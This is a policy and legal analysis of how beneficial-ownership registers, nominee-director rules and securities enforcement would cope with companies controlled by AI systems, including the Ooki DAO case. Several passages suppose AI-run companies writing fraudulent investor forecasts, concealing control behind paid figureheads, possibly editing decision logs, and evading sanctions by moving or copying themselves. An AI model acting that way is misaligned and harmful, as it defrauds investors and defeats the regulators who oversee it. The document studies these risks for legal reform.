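A bank that holds a company's money usually has to identify the company's beneficial owner, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Many countries also make companies report their beneficial owners to a government register. Lawmakers designed these rules to expose people who hide behind chains of companies or hired directors, but an AI-controlled company may have no one hiding behind it.

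### Two tests and a fallback

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. Under its Recommendation 24, countries should ensure that their authorities can get adequate, accurate and timely information on who owns and controls companies. Since a 2022 revision, countries must also have a public body hold this information or use an equally effective alternative.

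Andres Knobel is the lead researcher on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy. Knobel (2026), in *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information*, summarises how banks look for the beneficial owner of a company:

1. They look for anyone with 25 percent of the shares.
2. If they find nobody, or doubt the answer, they look for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a contract or a family relationship.
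3. If that fails too, they name a senior manager.

The last step gives the bank a human to list, but that person may own nothing and have joined the company a month ago.

For AI-controlled companies, the results depend mainly on who holds the shares:

| Company | Owner of 25 percent or more | Human who controls it by other means | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC with no members, whose founder has left | None | None | None, unless it appoints one |
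| Two LLCs that own each other, whose founder has left | None | None | None, unless they appoint one |
| Company with 1,000 small investors and one human officer | None | None | The officer |
| Company whose figurehead holds 60 percent of the votes | The figurehead | None | The figurehead |

The company with the figurehead would attract the least attention. Its entry in a register would even be correct, because the figurehead holds the votes and could use them to replace the software.

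For the LLCs, the answer depends largely on whether the founder has really left. In *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), Knobel points out that people have long been able to make two companies own each other. A founder who sets up such a pair but still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts is the beneficial owner, even without appearing in the chain of ownership. Knobel would also count someone who programs a company to follow fixed instructions, such as buying gold below a certain price, as a beneficial owner.

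Knobel argues that the control test fails when an AI system makes decisions that even its developers cannot predict or control, and that a founder with no technical background who just pays for the system has no actual influence over the company. This may exclude some founders who do have control. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation defines control as the *possibility* of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions. A founder who could rewrite the system's instructions has that possibility, even if they never use it. It is less clear whether someone who could only switch the system off has it too.

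### Should whoever benefits count?

Knobel proposes widening the definition to include any human who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially. Colombia already considers benefits such as a right to dividends. The reasoning is that people who set up AI-controlled companies will usually want the profits, and payments can be traced. Registers would then need to collect information on companies' bank accounts and payments, as well as people's passports.

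This would work well against an operator who lets an AI system run a company and collects the earnings, but badly if the AI system keeps them. Suppose an LLC with no members earns $2 million a year and spends it all on computing power and new projects. If benefit means a right to the profits, nobody benefits. If it means any financial gain, the definition covers the figurehead who is paid $36,000 a year to sign documents, and perhaps the owners of the data centre, but none of them makes the company's decisions. Knobel's argument is explicitly about a period in which humans still use AI to their own advantage, so it arguably doesn't cover an AI system that keeps its earnings.

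If the LLC raised money by selling profit shares, the investors would be the people who benefit. Knobel wants those who benefit from an AI-controlled company to count as owners and be available as defendants when it causes harm, but if the company defrauded its investors, that could make the victims liable for the fraud. Counting only people with a minimum share of the profits as owners would protect most of them. The EU regulation, for example, already treats a right to 25 percent of a company's profits as an ownership interest.

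In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Knobel later proposed requiring every company to have at least one human, regardless of where the money goes. That person's identity would be checked in person when the company was formed and whenever its ownership changed. Countries could require the person to be a resident, or have a licensed professional confirm that the person exists. The person would be liable if no other human was involved. This would rule out companies with no humans, including a pair of LLCs that own each other. But a figurehead would satisfy the requirement, so it would provide someone to hold responsible without revealing who makes the decisions.

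### The United States stops asking

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a national database of beneficial owners for law enforcement. Reporting began in January 2024. Most small companies had to give the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the name of every individual who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had "substantial control" over it. Senior officers counted as having substantial control, so an AI-controlled company with a figurehead president would have reported the president. FinCEN said in its guidance that it expected every company to have at least one person to report.

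In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. It made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change a victory for small businesses and said it would not compromise national security.

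Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that the remaining duty to report beneficial owners covers only certain companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction. Even these companies do not have to report their American owners. A Delaware LLC run by software therefore does not have to report its owners, and neither does a Cayman company that sells tokens online without registering in any state.

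This could change again. On 27 October 2026, 21 attorneys general sued to overturn the exemption, which they say covers 99.9 percent of businesses. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started deleting data. The Act is still in force, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to it, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports. A future administration could restore the reporting duty with a new rule, but might have to collect the data from scratch.

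Applications for a company tax number must still name a human, and a separate FinCEN rule from 2016 requires banks to identify one individual who manages each company they serve. In both cases, the company would normally name its figurehead.

### Britain checks identities

The United Kingdom has had a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or who otherwise controls the company. For years, the registrar, Companies House, did not verify what companies filed. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

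Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House. Existing directors had to do so over the following year, when their company filed its annual confirmation statement. People with significant control must also verify their identity. Both groups can use a government online service or an authorised agent, such as an accountant supervised under money laundering rules. Acting as a director without verification is an offence.

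These checks should remove most invented directors. Since every British company needs a human director, an AI-controlled one must now have at least one whose identity has been confirmed. But the check confirms only the director's identity, not who runs the business, and a company with many small shareholders can lawfully report that nobody has significant control.

### The European Union closes its registers and improves them

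A 2018 directive opened the EU's beneficial ownership registers to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down the public access rule in November 2022. The Irish Times' *ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a 'setback' in fight against crime* (2022) reports that the court found public access was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to preventing money laundering. People outside government and regulated firms now generally have to show a legitimate interest, such as investigating financial crime, to see the registers.

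The court extended this approach to shareholders in September 2026, after 17 minority shareholders complained about a Latvian law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) holds that a country may not put shareholders' personal data online without conditions on access. A foreign investor who wants to check on a small company may therefore learn less from an EU register than in 2021.

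The registers should become more reliable when the new anti-money-laundering regulation takes effect in July 2027. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that companies and banks will have to apply the ownership and control tests in parallel, because someone with no shares may still control a company. The registers' staff will have to verify entries, and under the European Union's *Article 10 Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024) they will be able to demand board minutes and contracts, inspect a company's premises and impose fines.

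The regulation also requires a company with no identifiable beneficial owner to file a statement saying so, with its reasons, and to give the details of its senior managers without presenting them as owners. A memberless LLC could complete the statement truthfully, but only natural persons count as senior managers, so an LLC whose sole manager was another company might have no names to give.

Foreign companies will also have to register if they start a business relationship with an EU bank or another firm that must check its customers. The memberless American LLC that wanted to sell tokens in Europe would have to register before a bank or custodian could hold its buyers' money. The bank or custodian would then have to be satisfied that it understood who controlled the LLC. It would probably turn the LLC away, since EU law bars such firms from taking on customers they cannot check.

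The statement that a company has no beneficial owner would be very useful to investors, but the directive does not guarantee them access to it. The directive guarantees access for public authorities, professional bodies and, on certain conditions, firms that have to check their customers.

For foundations, by contrast, the regulation always counts founders and managers as beneficial owners, even if they no longer control anything. If the same rule applied to memberless LLCs, a founder who set one up and withdrew would stay on record as a beneficial owner.

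### What formation agents do, and what they ask

Many people form companies through an agent, also called a corporate service provider. The agent files the papers and pays the government's fee, and may also supply an office address or a director. Most of these companies have lawful purposes, such as holding property or shares. FATF standards require agents to identify their customers, as do British and EU law. The United States has no general licensing system for agents.

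In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents followed the standard. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. In each email, they asked what it would cost to form a company and which identity documents the agent needed. They randomly varied how risky the consultant appeared. For example, some consultants came from countries with little corruption, while others came from very corrupt countries and claimed to work in government procurement.

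Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In the American part of the experiment, about 42 percent of those who replied asked for no identification. Reminding agents of the international rules did not make them more likely to comply.

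Most emails got no reply, but the agents who never answered were probably not avoiding suspicious customers. When the researchers sent them a harmless inquiry, the vast majority ignored that too.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. Findley and colleagues compare the two rounds:

| Response | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
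| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

The share of replies that asked for no identification rose from about 22 to 26 percent between the two rounds. The rounds used different pools of agents, so this is weak evidence that agents became more careless, but there is no sign of improvement after a decade of new rules. The second round took place before Britain's identity checks began, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test since.

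The same researchers also approached banks. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that banks and other financial firms still accepted customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime.

### Nominee directors and their duties

A nominee director is a registered director who acts on someone else's instructions. This is legal in many countries and often has an ordinary explanation. A foreign company may need a local resident on its subsidiary's board, or an investor may want a representative there.

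A nominee generally has the same duties as any other director. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires every director to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care. A nominee who approves everything the client sends breaches those duties, regardless of their contract with the client. British law also imposes some duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the board usually follows. An AI system that instructed the board would not be a shadow director, because it is not a person.

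FATF requires countries to control the use of nominees in at least one of three ways. The first, as described by the FSRC, the financial regulator of St Kitts and Nevis, is to have nominees disclose their status and the identity of the nominator who instructs them. The second is to license nominees and keep a record of their nominators, and the third is to ban nominees.

The new EU regulation relies on disclosure. A nominee director must keep information on the nominator and the nominator's beneficial owners and pass it to the company, which reports it to the register. This has two weaknesses when an AI system gives the instructions. The regulation defines a nominator as a legal entity or a natural person, so a figurehead who takes instructions only from an AI system arguably has no nominator to disclose. Even if the figurehead told the company about the AI system, that system would control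 what the company reported.

Some people have held far more directorships than anyone could properly carry out. In 1999 an English court disqualified a resident of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. The judge objected to people taking on so many directorships and then giving up all responsibility for them. The practice continued, and in 2012 the Guardian reported that Sarah Petre-Mears, who lived on the Caribbean island of Nevis, was a director of more than 1,200 companies, and that 28 nominee directors had together served over 21,000. Someone who worked 1,800 hours a year could spend an hour and a half a year on each of 1,200 companies.

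A company's registered director may be little help in finding who controls it. In December 2009, Thai authorities found North Korean weapons on a plane in Bangkok. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane. The company had a registered director, but Findley and colleagues write that there was no information on who controlled it.

### Would a nominee know that the client was an AI?

A nominee who receives instructions only by email probably could not tell whether they came from a person or an AI. In the shell company experiments, many agents offered to do business with customers who did not exist. A few suspected a scam. One told a fictitious customer that the email was probably "completely fraudulent", but invited him to phone in case it was not. The experiments show that an email exchange gives an agent little assurance that the customer is a real person. Humans wrote the emails,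 however, so the experiments do not show how well agents can recognise a machine.

The style of the emails would not show whether the client was software, because many human clients now use AI to write theirs. Prompt replies at all hours might come from software or from a firm with staff in several countries. The nominee might also deal only with a law firm or formation agent that passes on the client's instructions. With an hour and a half a year for each company, a nominee has little time to consider who the client is.

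A nominee who followed the rules would be in a better position, because they would have to ask questions that an AI system could not answer truthfully without revealing that no human was in charge. An agent who insisted on certified identification would need a real person's document. If it belonged to a human operator, the agent would have found a person, although that person might have handed every decision to the AI system. The nominee would still have to ask the operator who would be sending the instructions.

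Not knowing whether a person or a program requested a large payment would also be a poor excuse, because a director who exercised independent judgment would question the payment either way.

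## Does enforcement work when no human can be punished?

In the standard economic model of deterrence, a would-be wrongdoer commits an offence only if the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

Suppose a fraudulent share offering would bring in $5 million, with a 30 percent chance of a $20 million penalty. The expected penalty is:

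0.30 × $20,000,000 = $6,000,000

The fraud loses $1 million on average, so a rational fraudster would not attempt it. Now suppose that only the company is liable and that it will have $1 million left when the case ends. It cannot pay more than that, so the expected penalty falls to:

0.30 × $1,000,000 = $300,000

A larger fine would change nothing, because the company could not pay it. Better detection would not be enough either, because even if the SEC caught every such company, each would lose only $1 million after taking in $5 million. At a 30 percent chance of punishment, the company would need to have almost $17 million to lose before the fraud stopped being worthwhile.

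### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. As a result, people with few assets take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care when doing them.

In the model, care costs *x*, an accident happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as care increases, and the harm is *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. But if the injurer is always liable and has assets *y* smaller than *L*, a risk-neutral injurer minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Extra care then reduces the injurer's expected liability by less than it reduces the expected harm, so the injurer takes too little care. If *y* is small enough, the injurer takes none.

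The problem is milder when careful people escape liability altogether. Suppose the figurehead with $50,000 in savings has a 30 percent chance of losing all of it to investors, an expected loss of $15,000. A $10,000 investigation is worth paying for if it would give him a complete defence. If he were liable regardless and the investigation only cut the chance to 20 percent, it would save him $5,000 and he wouldn't bother. The due diligence defence in section 11 therefore gives a poor signer a better reason to investigate than strict liability would.

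Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate defendants who cannot pay from those nobody can catch. An AI-controlled company could be both, since it may have spent the money and its software may be running elsewhere under another name.

Shavell points out that people who have too little money to fear a civil judgment may still fear prison, so criminal law can deter some of them. The threat of prison does not deter an AI-controlled company, which can have just as little money.

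### What enforcement can take from a person

Securities enforcement uses several sanctions that work on people even when their companies are empty:

- Prosecutors can seek prison sentences for wilful violations.
- Courts can bar people from serving as officers or directors of public companies, and the SEC can bar them from the securities industry.
- Courts can order people to pay fines and hand over their profits, a remedy called disgorgement.
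- A public fraud case damages a person's reputation, which makes it harder to get another job or raise money again.

The SEC usually charges a small company and its founder together. On 26 August 2026 it filed a settled case against the start-up GenesisAI and its founder and former chief executive, Archil Cheishvili (SEC, 2026). GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors through Regulation Crowdfunding and Regulation A to build a marketplace for AI products. In its offerings, the company projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have as many as 25 "partnerships" and a waitlist of customers. According to the complaint, the marketplace was never commercially viable, the partnerships were not enforceable and there was no waitlist. The company's valuation, which passed $200 million in 2022, was based on Cheishvili's subjective estimates.

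Neither defendant admitted the allegations, but both agreed to injunctions against further violations. Subject to the court's approval, only Cheishvili will also pay $50,000 in disgorgement, about $9,000 in interest and a $50,000 penalty. That is about 2 percent of what investors put in, so the settlement is a weak deterrent even with a human defendant. If an AI system had run GenesisAI without a founder, the same settlement would have included only the injunction against the company.

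### The vanishing defendant

LoPucki argues that companies with no human controllers are "harder to catch and impossible to punish" because they have no bodies. They have no reason to fear death or capture, and they can sacrifice copies of themselves. LoPucki therefore expects them to do best in crime, where these advantages over human-run businesses matter most.

Securities enforcement depends on attributing conduct to humans and assessing their intent and control, but an AI agent can form and pursue plans for long periods without human direction at each step. Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, calls this problem "the vanishing defendant" in *Agentic AI And Securities Law* (2026), a five-part series for the legal news service Law360. He describes this autonomy as a "direct collision" with the existing system (quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026).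 Hall wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the SEC to develop the law case by case, as it did with crypto.

LoPucki's claim is about punishment. A regulator might know which system wrote a false prospectus but have no way to punish it. Hall's claim is mainly about attribution. The system might have a rich operator who could be punished, but nobody could show that the operator decided anything.

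### Fraud rules that require intent

Part of Hall's concern is *scienter*, the intent or recklessness that investors must prove under Rule 10b-5. Market manipulation raises the same difficulty because the doctrine, as described in the Davis Polk summary of Hall's third article, centers on someone who intends to mislead the market.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives an example close to GenesisAI. A founder gives several AI agents initial instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. One agent prepares an investor pitch with glowing forecasts of revenue and customer growth. If the forecasts are baseless, the pitch may be a fraudulent misrepresentation. But the agent is not a legal person, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for the agent's actions.

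Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. In a white paper, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who runs the company behind Delaware's AIC framework, argue that courts can treat AI the same way. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their argument, courts have always inferred intent from conduct and sometimes constructed it for policy reasons. If an AI system had the true sales figures in its records but sent investors much higher ones, a court could infer an intent to deceive without a theory of machine consciousness.

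This is a reasonable way to develop the law, but a company's intent has usually come from a human inside it. In a 2008 case against the equipment maker Tellabs, a federal appeals court in Chicago imagined General Motors announcing sales of a million vehicles when it had sold none. The court reasoned that investors could infer corporate scienter without naming the guilty executive, because officials who knew the truth must have approved such a dramatic announcement. In an AI-controlled company, perhaps no official would have known the announcement was false.

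The SEC can avoid much of this difficulty by using provisions that don't require proof of intent. It charged GenesisAI and Cheishvili under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence, alleging that they should have known the projections lacked a reasonable basis. It could make the same allegation against Kolt's founder, who let software write forecasts and checked nothing. Claims over unregistered sales require no proof of fault. The intent requirement is therefore a serious obstacle to private fraud suits and prosecutions, but a smaller one to the SEC's civil cases.

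### Can the law deter the AI system itself?

LoPucki's word "impossible" is too strong if punishment includes taking away something the system needs. Arbel and colleagues argue that nearly any goal requires money, energy and especially computing power, without which an AI system cannot run. If a sanction sets back the system's goals by more than the offence advances them, a competent system will obey the law even if it has no respect for the law and cannot suffer.

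How well enforcement deters an AI system depends on what the system expects to lose. Suppose an AI-controlled company could gain $5 million from fraud, but a conviction would destroy its honest business, which is worth $20 million in future profits. If the chance of conviction is 30 percent, the expected loss is $6 million, more than the gain. But a system that plans to raise money once, spend it on computing and abandon the company would lose only the unspent cash.

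A court can protect that cash by freezing the company's assets at the start of a case, provided a bank or exchange holds them. A freeze is much less effective if the system alone holds the keys to a crypto wallet. The sanction also has to reach the system that committed the offence. Without a persistent identifier, the system could start another business after losing the first.

### Developers and operators

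Shavell suggests extending liability to people connected with a judgment-proof injurer, as the law does by making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. This reduces risk to the extent that those people have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does.

A large AI developer has the assets to compensate investors, but usually knows little about what one customer's company tells them. It might monitor for obvious fraud or cut off a customer, but it can't do either if the company runs a model that anyone can download. Making developers pay for every false prospectus would give investors a defendant with money, but would also raise the price of AI for honest customers. The operator who sets the system's goals is better placed to prevent fraud, but may be poor, anonymous or abroad.

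Arbel and colleagues doubt that human liability can be enough even where it applies. A competent system may find that a harmful act advances its goals and commit it without telling anyone. Its operator would then pay for something that reasonable supervision might have missed. Liability would compensate investors if the operator had money, but it could not have made this operator more careful.

### Ooki DAO

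Ooki DAO's founders tried to shield a business from enforcement by removing themselves from it. The commodities regulator, the CFTC, brought a case under its own statute. The case shows how far a court will go to find a defendant, and what happens when the defendant doesn't answer.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded and controlled bZeroX LLC, which ran trading software on the Ethereum blockchain from June 2019. Customers put up collateral to place leveraged bets on crypto-asset prices. The law allowed such bets only on an approved exchange. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the software. The CFTC (2022) alleged that the founders had told their community the transfer would make the operation "enforcement-proof".

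On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The agency argued that token holders who voted had joined an unincorporated association, which the commodities statute treats as a "person". The settlement order also held the founders liable as members of the association, because state law makes members of a for-profit association personally liable for its debts.

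CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to that last step in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger* (2022). She imagined two token holders and a single vote on something unrelated to compliance. Only the one who voted would become liable for the DAO's violations. This would discourage people from voting even for proposals to obey the law. The CFTC had taken the rule from two contract disputes and a case about a broken leg. Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting the DAO's violations, a charge that depends on what they knew and did, not on their membership.

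The CFTC then had to deliver the lawsuit to a defendant with no address and no agent. Judge William Orrick let the agency post the papers in the help chat box on Ooki DAO's website and give notice in the online forum. Three crypto groups and the venture capital firm a16z challenged this. *Service of Process on a DAO* (Baker McKenzie, 2022) reports that Orrick responded by also ordering the CFTC to serve two token holders whose identities it knew. *CFTC Must Serve Ooki DAO Founders After Chat Box Uproar* (Jarvis, 2022) identifies them as the original founders.

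On 20 December Orrick ruled that the DAO had received proper notice, because the chat box and forum seemed to be its preferred ways of communicating and the posts had started a lot of discussion there and on Twitter. The judge also rejected the argument that the CFTC was suing a mere technology. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) explains that the token holders' control of the keys was decisive, because they could be liable for using the keys just as bZeroX could.

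Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO. A crypto company's lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said the likely reason was that anyone who appeared would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. Orrick called the absence a strategic decision. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* offers the more convincing explanation that no single holder had enough reason to bear the cost and risk of defending everyone else. The DAO did respond outside court, blocking American users after the CFTC sued (CoinDesk, 2023).

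On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick held that Ooki DAO was a "person" and imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory $214,514 for each of three violations (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). Because nobody contested the case, he accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true, which makes the ruling a weaker precedent than a decision after a trial. He also banned the DAO from trading and registration and ordered its website closed. The CFTC (2023) noted that the closure order also applied to companies providing web hosting or domain names.

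Kramer Levin's lawyers pointed out that to collect the penalty, the CFTC would have to connect tokens to real people, and that the founders, the obvious targets, had already settled. According to an unverified website, the DAO's treasury held over $3 million, nearly five times the penalty, but the people with the keys were probably outside the United States. There seems to be no public report that the CFTC collected the money. Closing the DAO's website was easier because it depended on identifiable companies, though technically skilled users could still reach the software through the blockchain.

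An AI-controlled issuer organized as an LLC would be easier to serve with legal papers than Ooki DAO was, because states require LLCs to name an agent to accept them. The CFTC's theory of liability, which treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, would fit such an issuer less well. In California, an unincorporated association needs at least two persons who have joined by mutual consent, and an AI system that holds the keys alone is not a person. If token holders could vote but the system ignored the results, the argument that they were in control would also fail.

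### Punishing gatekeepers instead

Auditors, lawyers, banks and funding portals have licences, reputations and assets to lose. Because regulators can punish them for helping a fraudulent issuer, they have a reason to refuse a suspicious one even if nothing can deter the issuer itself. The SEC took this approach in its case against the portal TruCrowd and its chief executive.

The approach works only when the offering needs a gatekeeper. A registered offering requires an auditor, while a company selling privately under Rule 506 may need only a bank account. Gatekeepers also accept any customer who pays if the penalties they face are too low, but penalties that are too high may lead them to reject every unusual company, including honest ones run openly by AI.

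Insurers could play a similar role if the law required issuers to carry liability insurance. With full coverage, a solvent insurer would pay for the harm. According to Shavell's model, the insured company would also take the right amount of care if the insurer could observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer could not observe it, a fully insured company would have no financial reason to be careful. An AI-controlled company might be unusually easy to observe because the insurer could require complete logs of the AI's decisions, though it would have to make sure that the AI did not edit them.

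The law could instead require minimum capital, as Delaware's AIC proposal would. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that such rules may exclude people with few assets from activities they should be able to pursue. This objection applies strongly to start-ups, which seek investors because they have little capital.

### Can buyers get their money back?

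Section 12(a)(1) gives buyers in an unlawful unregistered sale the right to a refund, called rescission. It suits cases against an AI-controlled seller because the buyer doesn't have to prove anyone's state of mind.

Buyers can again recover from the company only what it has left. If it raised $5 million and has $1 million left, splitting that in proportion to what each buyer invested would return 20 cents on the dollar, before legal costs. Buyers can also sue other sellers. In *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), the Supreme Court held that sellers include people who solicit the purchase for their own financial benefit or the securities owner's, so a paid human promoter could owe buyers the money even if the company had none. If a chatbot did all the soliciting, buyers might have no human promoter to sue.

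Rescission is also a poor deterrent, because even a solvent seller gives back little more than it took. If a seller has a 30 percent chance of having to refund $5 million, its expected loss is only about $1.5 million.

### How much does personal liability deter humans?

The argument that an AI issuer escapes deterrence assumes that punishing people deters fraud. That assumption is hard to test because researchers can study only the frauds that are discovered.

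Managers who are caught misrepresenting their company's finances usually suffer for it. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs. About 28 percent faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years. The risk of such penalties could plausibly deter a rational manager, but it did not deter these 2,206 people, and the study could not measure how many others it did deter.

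Outside directors have much less to fear. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. In other cases insurance or the company usually paid, so most outside directors are probably careful for reasons other than the money they could lose.

Differences between states also provide evidence. In 2001 Nevada shielded directors and officers from most personal liability under its corporate law. *What Happens in Nevada?* (Barzuza and Smith 2014) found that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. This is consistent with liability deterring misconduct, but much of the difference may exist because managers who wanted protection chose to incorporate there. Many corrections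 also involve errors rather than fraud.

A survey of managers gives the deterrence model less support. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) asked the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes how likely and how severe they thought punishment would be. Their answers only weakly predicted how well the homes complied with the law. Securities fraud offers larger gains and is more deliberate than violations of care standards, so the result does not show that fraudsters ignore punishment.

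The evidence is too mixed to say how much fraud personal liability prevents. If it prevents little, replacing a human with an AI system weakens deterrence less than Hall's and LoPucki's arguments suggest. But prison and industry bars also stop known offenders from committing fraud again, even if these penalties deter no one. Courts can bar a dishonest chief executive from running another company, but they have no established way to do the same to software.
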